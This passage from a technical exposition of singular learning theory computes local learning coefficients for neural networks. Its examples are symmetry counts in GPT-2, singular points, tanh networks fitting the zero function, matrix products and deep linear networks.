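| Value–output pairs | 144 × 64² | 589,824 |
| Key biases and value biases | 2 × 144 × 64 | 18,432 |
| Gains and shifts of the 24 normalisations inside the layers | 24 × 2 × 768 | 36,864 |
| One direction per row of every matrix that reads a normalised vector | 12 × (2,304 + 3,072) | 64,512 |
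| All-ones component of everything written to the stream, except token embeddings | 12 × (768 + 3,072 + 2) + 1,024 | 47,128 |
| Softmax shift | 768 | 768 |
| Total | | 1,347,352 |

Key biases don't affect the output because they add the same number to all the attention scores in a softmax. A value bias adds a constant vector to the head's output, so the layer's output bias can offset any change to it. The weights and biases applied after the gains and shifts can likewise offset changes to those gains and shifts.

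The total is 1.08% of the parameters, which lowers the upper bound on λ from about 62.2 million to about 61.5 million at a parameter that minimises the loss. Any continuous symmetry missing from the table would lower the bound further, but the rank test for an exact value is impractical for a model this size.

Small design choices can change the number of symmetry dimensions. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score the next token. With two separate matrices, one could rotate the whole residual stream around the all-ones direction and compensate in every matrix that reads or writes it, which would add 767 × 766/2 = 293,761 dimensions. The shared matrix can't compensate at both the input and the output, because the final gain multiplies each coordinate by a different number. The softmax shift remains a symmetry only because the position embeddings can cancel the change it makes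 at the input. Multiplying the entire stream by a constant is only nearly a symmetry, because GPT-2 adds 10⁻⁵ to the variance before dividing by its square root.

### Where the count goes wrong

Rescaling orbits are unbounded, so the volume law needs a bounded domain or a suitable prior. In the two-weight example, the area 8√ε·log R grows without limit as the box expands, but λ = 1/2 for any finite box and for a normal prior. If a and b are independent standard normal variables, their product has density about 0.134 at 1, so the prior mass of the low-loss region is about 0.27√ε.

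The size of the box still affects the free energy. In the running example, with a uniform prior, doubling the box divides the prior density by 2³²⁰ but also lengthens the orbits. For one unit with 11 incoming parameters and five outgoing weights, the low-loss volume grows as the sixth power of the box size, so doubling the box multiplies the volume for 20 units by 2¹²⁰. The free energy therefore rises by 200·log 2, or about 139 nats, while λ stays at 150. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, estimate coefficients by sampling under a normal prior centred on the chosen parameter, which they acknowledge departs from the theory.

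Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, changes λ if it is part of the average loss, so that its total grows with n. The penalty varies along the orbit and is smallest at one scale for each ReLU unit. For a small penalty, the running example then has no flat directions near its optimum, and λ returns to 160. For a full-rank matrix product, rotations of the inner channels preserve the penalty, so k(k − 1)/2 of the k² flat dimensions remain, or 2,016 of 4,096 for a head of width 64. A fixed prior doesn't grow with n, so it doesn't change λ.

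Another error comes from subtracting the dimension of the symmetry group when the orbit is smaller. Suppose that A has rank p and B has rank q. A matrix S = I + X, for small X, leaves A and B unchanged if A·X = 0 and B·Xᵀ = 0, and such X form a space of dimension (k − p)(k − q). The orbit therefore has dimension

k² − (k − p)(k − q).

If either factor has full rank k, the orbit keeps all k² dimensions. If both have rank 32 with k = 64, the orbit has 3,072 dimensions instead of 4,096. If both are zero, the orbit is a single point. Varadarajan and colleagues note this reduction for balanced factors of a teacher of rank r, where the orbit has dimension r(2k − r). The rule still fails with the corrected g, because the rank of J also falls below P − g at these points.

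The rank can fall even when the orbit keeps its full size. In the running example, a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero still has a one-dimensional rescaling orbit if its incoming weights are nonzero. But changing those incoming weights doesn't affect the output, so the unit contributes 5 to the rank of J instead of 15. Kohn and colleagues find a similar loss in power-activation networks, where an inactive or duplicated unit adds at least m − 1 dimensions to the set of equivalent parameters. Here m is the smaller of the two neighbouring layer widths.

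ReLU networks can also have extra flat directions across large regions of parameter space. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, a seven-parameter network with one input, two hidden units and a ReLU on the output. Rescaling the two hidden units accounts for two flat directions, which leaves five dimensions. At some parameters the function has five degrees of freedom (two bend points, two slopes and an offset). At others the output ReLU cuts off everything that the first hidden unit contributes, and one bend point and one slope describe the function. If the inputs cover the real line, the local coefficient is 5/2 in the first case and 1 in the second. The rescalings account for only two of the five flat directions in the second case.

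## Crossings, cusps and higher-order flatness

The formula λ = (P − g)/2 holds where the Jacobian has rank P − g. At a singular point the rank is lower and the formula gives only an upper bound. From here on, J stands for the rank, the number of independent ways the outputs can change to first order. J can be less than P − g because the optimal set contains a piece with more flat directions than the symmetries produce, because several pieces cross, or because K grows more slowly than a quadratic along directions that are not flat. People call all of these singular points, although they change λ by different amounts and a crossing may change only the multiplicity m.

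### Larger pieces, crossings and slow growth

Suppose the target in the running example needs only 19 hidden units, and set the five outgoing weights of the 20th unit to zero. Such a unit contributes 5 to the rank instead of 15, as the previous section explained, so K rises quadratically in 290 directions. The other 30 are flat (11 from the incoming parameters of that unit and 19 from the rescalings of the others), and the local coefficient is 145 instead of 150. (A ReLU unit that no input switches on saves still more, but that depends on the data.)

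A redundant tanh unit with p incoming parameters u, including its bias, and q outgoing weights v gives a crossing. Near u = 0, v = 0, its contribution to K lies between two positive multiples of |u|²·|v|², which vanishes on the two pieces u = 0 and v = 0. With r = |u| and s = |v|, this product is r²s² and the volume element is proportional to r^(p−1)·s^(q−1). The rule (h + 1)/(2k) from the first section gives p/2 and q/2, and λ is the smaller of the two. The crossing therefore has the same λ as its larger piece alone, or as either piece if p = q. If p and q differ, m = 1, and if they are equal, m rises to 2. The cross (w₁w₂)² is the case p = q = 1.

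Crossings of more than two pieces can lower λ. Let K be the square of a product of k linear functions of two parameters, so the optimal set is k lines through the origin. In polar coordinates, K is r^(2k) times a function of the angle, and the volume element contributes one factor of r, so the origin gives 2/(2k) = 1/k. Each line on its own gives 1/2. With two lines, the origin also gives 1/2, so λ is unchanged and a logarithmic factor appears. With three lines, λ falls to 1/3.

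K can grow slowly without a crossing. The gap K = (x² − y³)² vanishes on a single curve with a cusp at the origin. Away from the cusp, K is quadratic across the curve and λ = 1/2. Near the origin, K ≤ ε throughout a box with sides proportional to ε^(1/4) in x and ε^(1/6) in y, because x² and y³ are then both of order √ε. The area of the box is proportional to ε^(1/4 + 1/6) = ε^(5/12). The substitution x = t³u, y = t² confirms this exponent. It turns K into t¹²(u² − 1)² with volume factor 2t⁴, which gives (4 + 1)/12 = 5/12 from t and 1/2 from u, and λ is the smaller of the two.

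| Loss gap K | Optimal set | Half the codimension | λ at the origin | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁²(w₂² + w₃²) | a plane and a line | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (xy)² | two lines | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| (xy(x + y))² | three lines | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| (x² − y³)² | one curve with a sharp point | 1/2 | 5/12 | 1 |

The table lists the codimension of the largest piece. J is zero at the origin in all four rows, so its rank alone does not determine λ, though it does confine λ to a range.

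### Bounds from the rank

Choose J combinations of the outputs whose first derivatives at w₀ are independent, and use their deviations from the target as coordinates x₁, …, x_J. The symmetries supply g further coordinates on which no output depends. Call the remaining P − g − J coordinates z. To first order every other output is a combination of the x's. When x = 0, the deviations of these other outputs form a function ρ(z) with no constant or linear terms, and when x is not zero they differ from ρ(z) by at most a multiple of |x|. It follows that K lies between two positive multiples of

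|x|² + |ρ(z)|².

The two terms involve separate coordinates, so their coefficients add, a rule that Aoyagi also proves for any number of groups. The first term contributes J/2. The second cannot contribute less than zero. Since ρ starts at second order, |ρ(z)|² is at most a multiple of |z|⁴, so its low-loss region contains a ball whose radius is proportional to ε^(1/4), and its coefficient is at most (P − g − J)/4. Adding up,

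J/2 ≤ λ ≤ (P − g + J)/4.

When J = P − g, the two bounds are equal and give the formula of the previous section. Otherwise, each rank that the Jacobian loses beyond those lost to the symmetries lowers λ by between 1/4 and 1/2. The reduction is 1/2 per rank when the lost directions are exactly flat, as for the unit with zero outgoing weights, where J = 290 and λ = 145. It is 1/4 per rank when K grows like a fourth power in all the lost directions.

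The argument requires outputs that are twice differentiable in the parameters. With ReLU, K can grow like a third power instead of a fourth, so the second term can contribute up to (P − g − J)/3. The guaranteed reduction in λ for each lost rank is then only 1/6.

Two hidden units with identical weights show what happens inside the range. Let the target again need 19 units, and let two units of the network share the work of one target unit equally. A pair of distinct units would contribute 30 to the rank, but this pair contributes 15, because only the sum of its first-order changes matters. So J = 285, and λ lies between 142.5 and 147.5. To find the exact value, let D be the ten numbers that measure how far apart the creases of the two units lie, and C the four numbers that measure how far their outgoing weight vectors are from parallel. Apart from 15 quadratic directions, K behaves like

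|C|²·|D|² + |D|³.

The first term is the error on inputs where both units are active. The second comes from the strip between the two creases. The strip's width and the output error within it are both proportional to |D|. One more direction, which shifts output weight from one copy to the other, is flat.

For K ≤ ε, |D| must be at most of order ε^(1/3) and |C|·|D| at most of order √ε. Most of the volume lies where |C| is of order ε^(1/6), so the volume is proportional to ε^(10/3 + 4/6) = ε⁴. The local coefficient is therefore 142.5 + 4 = 146.5. If the outgoing vectors are clearly not parallel, the ten directions of D are quadratic and the coefficient is 147.5. For this network, a duplicated unit lowers λ by at most 3.5, and a unit with zero outgoing weights lowers it by 5.

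### Graziani's theorem on cusps

For polynomial networks, Graziani proves the upper bound. Let d be the number of parameters minus the dimension of the symmetry group. If the Jacobian has rank r < d at a full parameter (one with no inactive or duplicated units) in the interior of the domain, the local learning coefficient there is at most (d + r)/4, which is strictly less than d/2. As above, the proof removes the symmetry coordinates and then applies a rank bound due to Lin.

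Graziani calls a function a cusp if the network's Jacobian has less than its typical rank at some parameter that computes the function. The simplest model with a cusp has one parameter t and outputs t² and t³. The outputs trace a curve with a sharp point at t = 0, where both derivatives vanish. When the target is that point, K is proportional to t⁴ + t⁶ and λ = 1/4, which equals the bound for d = 1 and r = 0. The optimal set is the single parameter t = 0, and this sharp point is in the space of functions, unlike the sharp point of (x² − y³)², which is in the optimal set.

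So a singularity in the set of computable functions lowers λ only if it is a cusp, at least for functions that need every unit of the network. Nodes, where separate branches cross, do not change λ (see the section on discrete symmetries). But λ can also fall where the set of computable functions has no singular point. The functions computed by the one-unit network b·a^r·x^r from that section form a straight line, yet λ drops at the zero target. At a parameter with a = 0 and b ≠ 0, the rescaling orbit has dimension 1 and J is 0, so the upper bound is (2 − 1 + 0)/4 = 1/4. The coefficient equals this bound for r = 2 and is below it for r = 3, where K grows like the sixth power of a.

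### A smooth point where λ is below half the codimension

Singular parameters can lie at smooth points of the optimal set, not only at crossings or sharp points. In the binomial mixture from the first section, which Kurumadani analyses, λ has its low value of 3/4 at a smooth point. Near that point, the optimal set is the line on which both success probabilities equal 1/2. The model has three parameters, so the line has codimension 2, and λ is less than half the codimension, which is 1.

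The missing quarter comes from how two similar components affect a mixture. Moving both success probabilities in the same direction changes the mean of the distribution, a first-order effect. Moving them apart with the mean fixed changes only the spread, by an amount proportional to the square of the move. So J = 1 along the whole line, and one of the two directions leaving it is quartic.

After the change of coordinates, K is x² + 8y⁴ up to higher-order terms. Kurumadani turns this into a product of powers using two blow-ups, substitutions that replace one coordinate by its ratio to another. In one chart of the first blow-up, y = xv gives K = x²(1 + 8x²v⁴), which is a power of x times a positive function. In the other, x = yu gives K = y²(u² + 8y²). The bracket vanishes at u = y = 0, so that point needs a second blow-up, with y = us in one chart and u = yq in the other.

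| Chart | K | Volume factor | Candidates for λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = xv | x²(1 + 8x²v⁴) | \|x\| | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 |
| x = yu, away from u = 0 | y²(u² + 8y²) | \|y\| | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 |
| x = yu, then y = us | u⁴s²(1 + 8s²) | u²·\|s\| | (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4 from u, (1 + 1)/2 = 1 from s |
| x = yu, then u = yq | y⁴(q² + 8) | y² | (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4 |

The smallest candidate is 3/4, and no chart has two coordinates that attain it, so m = 1. The volume factors from successive blow-ups multiply. In the third row, the first substitution contributes |y| = |us| and the second contributes |u|.

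The same paper gives a general formula for smooth points of the optimal set. If the codimension is c, the rank is J, and K grows like the 2k-th power in each of the other c − J directions, then

λ = J/2 + (c − J)/(2k).

In every remaining direction, the k-th order changes in the outputs must be linearly independent of the first-order changes. In the binomial mixture, c = 2, J = 1 and k = 2, which gives a learning coefficient of 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

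The formula stops working if the second component has mixing weight τ = 0. Moving the second success probability by y changes the spread by an amount proportional to τy², which vanishes at τ = 0. Kurumadani points out that this parameter is a singular point of the optimal set and needs further blow-ups. The splitting argument still applies directly, because K is comparable to x² + τ²y⁴. The first term contributes 1/2 and the second contributes the smaller of 1/2 and 1/4, so λ is again 3/4. Two lines of optimal parameters cross here. Away from the crossing, the local coefficient is 1 on the line τ = 0 and 3/4 on the line y = 0, and the crossing has the lower value.

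For mixtures of H binomials that fit a target with H₀ components, Kurumadani derives the upper bound (3H₀ + H − 2)/4 on the learning coefficient, if each binomial has at least 2H₀ trials. With five components and a target that has one, the bound is 1.5, while half the parameter count is 4.5. Each extra component adds two parameters but raises the bound by only 1/4.

### A tanh network that fits the zero function

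Higher-order flatness has its strongest effect in a network with one input, one output and H tanh units without biases:

f(x) = a₁·tanh(b₁x) + … + a_H·tanh(b_H x).

The target is the zero function, and the network has P = 2H parameters and no continuous symmetries. The network computes the zero function when each unit has a zero incoming or outgoing weight. It also does so when units whose incoming weights agree up to sign have outgoing weights that cancel. These conditions define pieces that all have dimension H. For H = 2, the pieces are six planes in a four-dimensional space, and they all meet at the origin. The local coefficient at a typical point with all outgoing weights zero is half the codimension, H/2.

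The true coefficient is much smaller. Aoyagi (2008), in *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory*, gives an exact formula for networks with one input, with a proof similar to one that she and Watanabe had published in 2005. With one output and the zero target it reduces to

λ = (H + i² + i)/(4i + 2),

where i is the integer part of √H.

| H | i | λ | Half the codimension | P/2 |
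|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 16 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 128 | 11 | 5.65 | 64 | 128 |

When H is a perfect square the formula simplifies to √H/2, so the coefficient grows like the square root of the width.

We can check the formula with a scaling argument. The series tanh z = z − z³/3 + 2z⁵/15 − … contains only odd powers, so the coefficient of x^(2s−1) in f is a constant times the sum

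S_s = a₁b₁^(2s−1) + … + a_H·b_H^(2s−1).

K is small when all these sums are small. Suppose the incoming weights all have size t, so b_h = t·β_h with β_h of order 1. Then S_s is t^(2s−1) times a linear function of the outgoing weights, and the first H of these linear functions are independent if the |β_h| are distinct and nonzero. Small incoming weights therefore suppress the high powers of x, and the outgoing weights have to cancel only the low ones.

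Suppose they cancel the lowest i odd powers. The next power is x^(2i+1), and it stays within the tolerance if t^(2i+1) is about √ε, so t = ε^(1/(4i+2)). The incoming weights then occupy a volume of about t^H. The s-th cancellation confines one combination of the outgoing weights to a width of √ε/t^(2s−1). Because 1 + 3 + … + (2i − 1) = i², the total volume is about

t^H · ε^(i/2) · t^(−i²), with exponent i/2 + (H − i²)/(4i + 2).

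The exponent equals (H + i² + i)/(4i + 2). Raising i by one lowers it exactly when H is larger than (i + 1)², so the exponent is smallest when i is the integer part of √H. When H is a perfect square, a range of sizes t gives the same exponent, and summing over them adds a factor of log(1/ε), which makes m = 2 at the origin. The scaling argument counts only part of the low-loss region, so by itself it proves an upper bound on λ. Aoyagi's theorem shows that the bound is exact.

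For H = 128, the outgoing weights cancel 11 powers, up to x²¹. These cancellations contribute 11/2 to λ, while the incoming weights contribute only 7/46. The incoming weights must be of size ε^(1/46), which is still 0.74 at ε = 10⁻⁶. A later section covers the dispute over whether networks reach this regime with realistic amounts of data.

For H = 2, λ can be computed directly near a smooth point of the optimal set. Take b₁ = b₂ = 0 and let a₁ and a₂ be nonzero with different absolute values. Use S₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ as a coordinate in place of b₁. Where S₁ = 0, the second sum equals a₂b₂³(1 − a₂²/a₁²), a nonzero multiple of b₂³. So K is comparable to S₁² + b₂⁶, and λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. Kurumadani's formula for smooth points gives the same value with c = 2, J = 1 and k = 3. Near this parameter the optimal set is a plane with no crossing, so the reduction from 1 to 2/3 comes entirely from the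 slow growth of K.

### More inputs, other activations and other targets

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) extends the calculation to several inputs and outputs and to any analytic activation σ with σ(0) = 0. It describes the result as a shopping problem. For the zero target, list the monomials in the inputs that the network has to cancel, with one copy for each output. Then select monomials from the lowest degree up, fractions allowed, until their total degree reaches the number of incoming weights or the number selected reaches the number of outgoing weights. The upper bound on λ is half the number selected.

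In the one-input tanh network with 128 units, the items have sizes 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the capacity is 128. The first eleven items take up 121, and the remaining 7 fits 7/23 of the next, for a total of 11.30 items. Half of that is 5.65, the exact value. With more inputs, the capacity grows, but so does the number of monomials with small sizes. The table applies the rule to 128 tanh units with one output.

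| Inputs | Upper bound on λ | P/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.65 | 128 |
| 2 | 18 | 192 |
| 3 | 34.6 | 256 |
| 4 | 52 | 320 |
| 5 or more | 64 | 384 or more |

With five or more inputs, the budget covers the entire demand and the bound is 64, the same bound we get by setting all 128 outgoing weights to zero. The large reduction in the one-input network therefore depends on having many units per input, because few low-degree monomials then constrain many weights. With two or more inputs, the rule gives only an upper bound. The true coefficient is lower for some networks with linear units, whose matrix products we discuss in the next section.

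The activation affects the bound through the orders of its nonzero derivatives at zero. These are 1, 3, 5 and so on for tanh; 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on for swish, x/(1 + e^(−x)); and every positive integer for e^x − 1. With 128 units, one input and one output, the rule gives 5.65 for tanh, 5.89 for swish and 7.75 for e^x − 1. The bound is lower for activations that skip more orders because they leave fewer low-order constraints.

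Suppose a nonzero target needs H* tanh units and the network has more. The spare units can have zero weights, or they can copy the incoming weight of a needed unit and have zero outgoing weights. Kurumadani computes a bound for each arrangement with one input. With one output and a single spare unit, zero weights add 1/2 to the coefficient and copying adds 1/4. Copying adds less because adjusting the needed unit can cancel the first-order effect of any difference between the two incoming weights. Only the squared difference, multiplied by the spare unit's outgoing weight, remains to be cancelled. So a two-unit tanh network with a one-unit target has λ = 1 + 1/4 = 5/4, while P/2 is 2.

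For tanh with up to nine spare units, copying units gives a bound at least as low as setting weights to zero. With ten or more, zero weights give the smaller bound. For swish, the change comes after 17 spare units. In the tanh case, the smaller of the two bounds equals the exact coefficient Aoyagi derived. The better arrangement therefore depends on both the width and the target, and estimates started from a network with dead units and from one with duplicated units can differ even though both networks compute the same function.

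## Worked example: a matrix product wider than its target needs

A product of two matrices is the simplest model that combines a continuous symmetry with singular points, and its learning coefficient has an exact formula. Take

K(A, B) = ‖A·Bᵀ − C‖²,

where A and B are d × k matrices with k ≤ d, C is a target of rank r, and ‖·‖² stands for the sum of squared entries. This K describes a linear network with d inputs, k hidden units and d outputs. Up to constant factors it also describes the query–key pair of an attention head, if the loss responds quadratically to every change in the product. When r = k, symmetry alone gives λ = (2dk − k²)/2, as in the section on continuous symmetries. When r is smaller, the product has k − r more channels than the target needs, a channel being a column of A together with the matching column of B.

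### Separating the quadratic directions

Rotating the inputs and outputs changes neither volumes nor K, so we may assume that C is zero except for r positive singular values at the start of its diagonal. Let Σ be the r × r block that holds them. Write M = A·Bᵀ and cut M into blocks, with M₁₁ the top-left r × r block and M₁₂, M₂₁ and M₂₂ the others. Near the target M₁₁ is close to Σ and therefore invertible. The Schur complement

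R = M₂₂ − M₂₁·M₁₁⁻¹·M₁₂

is what row operations leave in the place of M₂₂ once they have cleared M₂₁. The rank of M is r plus the rank of R, so R holds whatever rank the product has beyond the target's.

We can use R as a coordinate instead of M₂₂, because each determines the other when the remaining blocks are known. At the target M₁₂, M₂₁ and R are all zero, so K lies between two positive multiples of

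‖M₁₁ − Σ‖² + ‖M₁₂‖² + ‖M₂₁‖² + ‖R‖².

The first three terms contain r² + 2r(d − r) = r(2d − r) numbers. Collect them in a vector u.

To express R through the factors, let A₁ and B₁ be the first r rows of A and B, and A₂ and B₂ the other rows. Substituting M = A·Bᵀ gives

R = A₂·Π·B₂ᵀ, with Π = I − B₁ᵀ·(A₁·B₁ᵀ)⁻¹·A₁.

Π is a projection of rank k − r. It discards the r combinations of channels that carry the target and keeps the k − r that are spare. A choice of basis for the spare combinations splits R into a product V·S, where V has size (d − r) × (k − r) and S has size (k − r) × (d − r). V is the part of A₂ that lies in the spare channels, and S is the corresponding part of B₂. Up to constant factors, then,

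K = |u|² + ‖V·S‖².

The two factors have 2dk entries. Of these, u accounts for r(2d − r), and V and S together for 2(d − r)(k − r). The remaining r(2k − r) coordinates are flat because they have no effect on the product.

Varadarajan and colleagues derive this form at the balanced parameter, where each factor takes the square root of every singular value and the spare columns of both factors are zero. But the derivation only requires M₁₁ to be invertible, and M₁₁ = Σ at every optimal parameter, so the same coordinates work at all of them. V and S are both zero at the balanced parameter, and at other optimal parameters they can be any pair with V·S = 0.

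The number of flat coordinates is also the dimension of the orbit at the balanced parameter. As the section on continuous symmetries noted, the orbit is smaller than k² there. The (k − r)² symmetry dimensions that only mix the spare channels act on columns of zeros and move nothing, which leaves

k² − (k − r)² = r(2k − r).

The symmetry among the spare channels still acts on nearby parameters, replacing V by V·Y and S by Y⁻¹·S for an invertible matrix Y. This leaves V·S unchanged, so the contribution of ‖V·S‖² to λ already accounts for the symmetry. Subtracting another (k − r)²/2 from λ would count it twice.

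### Three targets for a product of 4 × 2 matrices

Let d = 4 and k = 2, so P = 16 and P/2 = 8. Since u and (V, S) are separate groups of coordinates, λ is r(2d − r)/2 plus the learning coefficient of ‖V·S‖².

A target of rank 2 leaves no spare channels. K has 12 quadratic directions and 4 flat ones, which gives λ = 6 and m = 1.

For a target of rank 1, V is a column of three numbers and S is a row of three. Then ‖V·S‖² = |V|²·|S|², which is the crossing from the previous section with three parameters on each side. It has coefficient 3/2 and multiplicity 2. The seven components of u add 7/2, so λ = 5 and m = 2.

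For the zero target K has no quadratic part, and K = ‖A·Bᵀ‖². We can find the volume of the low-loss region from the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ of A. After a rotation of the two channels, K ≤ ε becomes

σ₁²·|b₁|² + σ₂²·|b₂|² ≤ ε,

where b₁ and b₂ are the rotated columns of B, each with four entries. When both singular values exceed √ε, the allowed B therefore fill a volume proportional to (√ε/σ₁)⁴·(√ε/σ₂)⁴. The 4 × 2 matrices A with singular values near σ₁ and σ₂ fill a volume proportional to σ₁²σ₂²(σ₁² − σ₂²), or about σ₁⁴σ₂² when σ₂ is much the smaller. The product of the two volumes is ε⁴/σ₂². Integrating over σ₂ from √ε upward gives a multiple of ε^(7/2), and values of σ₂ below √ε add a term of the same order. So λ = 3.5 and m = 1.

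The table collects the three cases at the balanced parameter, with g the dimension of the orbit and J the rank of the Jacobian.

| Rank of target | P | g | J | Remaining directions, P − g − J | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 16 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 3.5 | 1 |

The rank bounds in the previous section put λ between 3.5 and 5 for the rank-1 target and between 0 and 4 for the zero target. For the rank-1 target, λ equals the upper bound because the remaining directions contribute exactly 1/4 each. For the zero target, λ is half a unit below the upper bound.

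Statisticians know this model as reduced-rank regression, and Aoyagi and Watanabe found its coefficient for all sizes in 2005. Varadarajan and colleagues apply that theorem to the block V·S and obtain

λ = r(2d − r)/2 + [(d − r)(k − r) − ⌊(k − r)²/4⌋]/2,

where ⌊·⌋ means rounding down. The multiplicity is 1 if k − r is even and 2 if it is odd. With d = 4 and k = 2 the formula gives 12/2 = 6, then 7/2 + 3/2 = 5, then (8 − 1)/2 = 3.5, in agreement with the table.

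The singular-value integral also explains the general formula. Put s = k − r and a = d − r. When the singular values of V are well separated and above √ε, the j-th largest contributes a factor of ε^(a/2)·σ^(s−2j) to the integrand. For j below (s + 1)/2, values of σ of order 1 dominate the integral, and this singular value adds a/2 to λ. For j above (s + 1)/2, values near √ε dominate, and it adds (2j − s − 1)/2 less than that. These reductions add up to half of ⌊s²/4⌋. If s is odd, the integrand for the middle singular value is proportional to 1/σ, which integrates to a logarithm and raises m to 2.

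### What lowers the coefficient

In the zero-target problem, no continuous symmetry moves the parameter at the origin, yet λ there is 4.5 below P/2. The reduction may come from the branch point, where the pieces of the optimal set meet. We can test this by computing the local coefficient on each piece.

For the zero target, the optimal set has three pieces. In the first, A = 0 and B is arbitrary. In the second, B = 0 and A is arbitrary. In the third, both factors have rank at most 1 and use different channels. After a change of channel basis, a typical point of the third piece is A = (x, 0) and B = (0, y), where x and y are columns of four numbers.

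Near a point with A = 0 and B of rank 2, every one of the eight entries of A has to stay small, so J = 8 and λ = 4. On the rank-one piece, the product changes to first order only when A gains a column α in the channel that B uses, or when B gains a column β in the channel that A uses. The change is

x·βᵀ + α·yᵀ.

The columns α and β have eight entries between them, but both can produce the change x·yᵀ, so only seven of the changes are independent. The optimal set therefore has codimension 7 here, and λ = 3.5. Keeping the product at zero takes fewer independent constraints when each factor uses one channel than when one factor must be entirely zero.

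The next table gives the local coefficient at the optimal parameters that are not balanced. Exchanging A and B leaves every row the same.

| Rank of target | Rank of A | Rank of B | g | J | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 1 |

The branch point at the origin gets its λ from the largest piece that passes through it, the rank-one piece. A typical point of that piece is smooth, with K quadratic in seven directions and flat in nine. The singular-value integral agrees with this, since most of the volume came from σ₁ of order 1 and σ₂ of order √ε. Such parameters lie close to the rank-one piece and mostly far from the origin.

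For the rank-1 target, the balanced parameter lies where two pieces of equal size meet. The spare column of A is free on one piece, and the spare column of B is free on the other. All these parameters have λ = 5, but m is 2 where the pieces meet and 1 elsewhere on the pieces.

At the smooth points for the rank-1 target where A has rank 2 and B has rank 1, the orbit has its full dimension of 4, which lowers λ from 8 to 6. The optimal set has two more flat directions there, which lower λ from 6 to 5. They exist because the plane spanned by the two columns of A must contain the one output direction the target uses, but can otherwise rotate around that direction, since B gives the spare column zero weight.

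How much of the gap between λ and P/2 comes from symmetry therefore depends on the parameter, even among parameters with the same λ. At a typical point of the rank-one piece, the gap is 4.5. Three orbit directions account for 1.5 of it, and six other flat directions, three for the direction of x and three for the direction of y, account for the other 3. At the origin, the gap is also 4.5, but all of it comes from the singularity.

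Correcting the orbit dimension can make an estimate worse. For the rank-1 target, the uncorrected count (P − k²)/2 gives 6, and the corrected count at the balanced parameter gives (16 − 3)/2 = 6.5. Both are upper bounds on the true value of 5, but the uncorrected count is closer because it applies to nearby parameters whose orbits have the full dimension k².

With s spare channels and a = d − r, V can use j of them and S the other s − j. The same counting as for the rank-one piece gives

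a·s − j(s − j)

constraints, and an even split minimises this number. The formula's term ⌊s²/4⌋ is the largest value of j(s − j). If s is odd, two splits tie for the largest piece, and m is 2 at the balanced parameter, where they meet. Varadarajan and colleagues point out the tie, but they calculate λ only on the orbit of the balanced parameter and leave open the parameters whose spare columns are nonzero and cancel. The coordinates (u, V, S) settle those cases too. If V has rank p and S has rank q at such a parameter, the Jacobian gains (p + q)a − pq quadratic directions, and what remains is a smaller product with s − p − q spare channels. For d = 4 and k = 2, this gives the rows of the second table.

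### The size of the effect in an attention head

In the small example, symmetry lowers λ by 2 and a single spare channel lowers it by 1 more. The proportions are very different in a matrix pair the size of a GPT-2 small head, where d = 768, k = 64 and P/2 = 49,152. The table applies the formula to targets of different rank.

| Rank of target | λ | Below P/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 47,104 | 2,048 |
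| 32 | 35,712 | 13,440 |
| 0 | 24,064 | 25,088 |

When the target uses all 64 channels, λ is 4% below P/2, entirely because of symmetry. When it uses half of them, λ is 27% below P/2. Each spare channel lowers λ by about (2d − k − r)/4, which is between 352 and 368 here. The k² symmetry dimensions of the whole pair lower λ by 2,048 in total, less than six spare channels do.

These values hold only if the target has rank exactly r. If the smaller singular values of C are nonzero, λ is 47,104, however small they are. But given n data points with unit noise and inputs of ordinary size, a singular value well below 1/√n is barely distinguishable from zero, as with the merging wells in the section on discrete symmetries. Varadarajan and colleagues have not yet compared their exact values with sampled estimates.

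### Longer products

A deep linear network multiplies N weight matrices with no activation functions between them. Its layers have widths d₀ (the input), d₁, …, d_N (the output), and its loss gap is ‖W_N⋯W₁ − C‖² up to constant factors. Aoyagi proved a formula for the global λ in 2024 and restated it in her later paper on ReLU networks.

To apply it, compute the excess d_i − r of every width over the rank of the target and sort the excesses by size. Find the largest ℓ for which the ℓ + 1 smallest excesses add up to at least ℓ times the largest of them. Let T be the sum of these ℓ + 1 excesses, let Q be the sum of their squares, and let a = T − ℓ(⌈T/ℓ⌉ − 1), where ⌈·⌉ means rounding up. Then

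λ = r(d₀ + d_N − r)/2 + T²/(4ℓ) − Q/4 + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ) and m = a(ℓ − a) + 1.

For widths 4, 2, 4 and the zero target, the excesses are 2, 4 and 4. Their sum, 10, is at least 2·4 = 8, so ℓ = 2, T = 10, Q = 36 and a = 2. The formula gives λ = 100/8 − 9 = 3.5 and m = 1, as before.

Only the smallest excesses enter T and Q, so a layer that is wide enough does not affect λ. In a network with four inputs, four outputs and the zero target, λ rises with the hidden width until it reaches 8 at seven hidden units. It is still 8 with a hundred hidden units, when P is 800. This is half the number of entries in the product, which is the largest λ possible for a network that computes a 4 × 4 matrix. If some layer has width exactly r, all the terms after the first are zero, and λ = r(d₀ + d_N − r)/2 at any depth. Aoyagi shows that biases in every layer raise λ by only half the output width in total, since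 together they can only shift the output.

The next table keeps all widths at 4 and the target at zero, and varies the number of matrices.

| Number of matrices | P/2 | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 24 | 5.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 32 | 5 | 1 |
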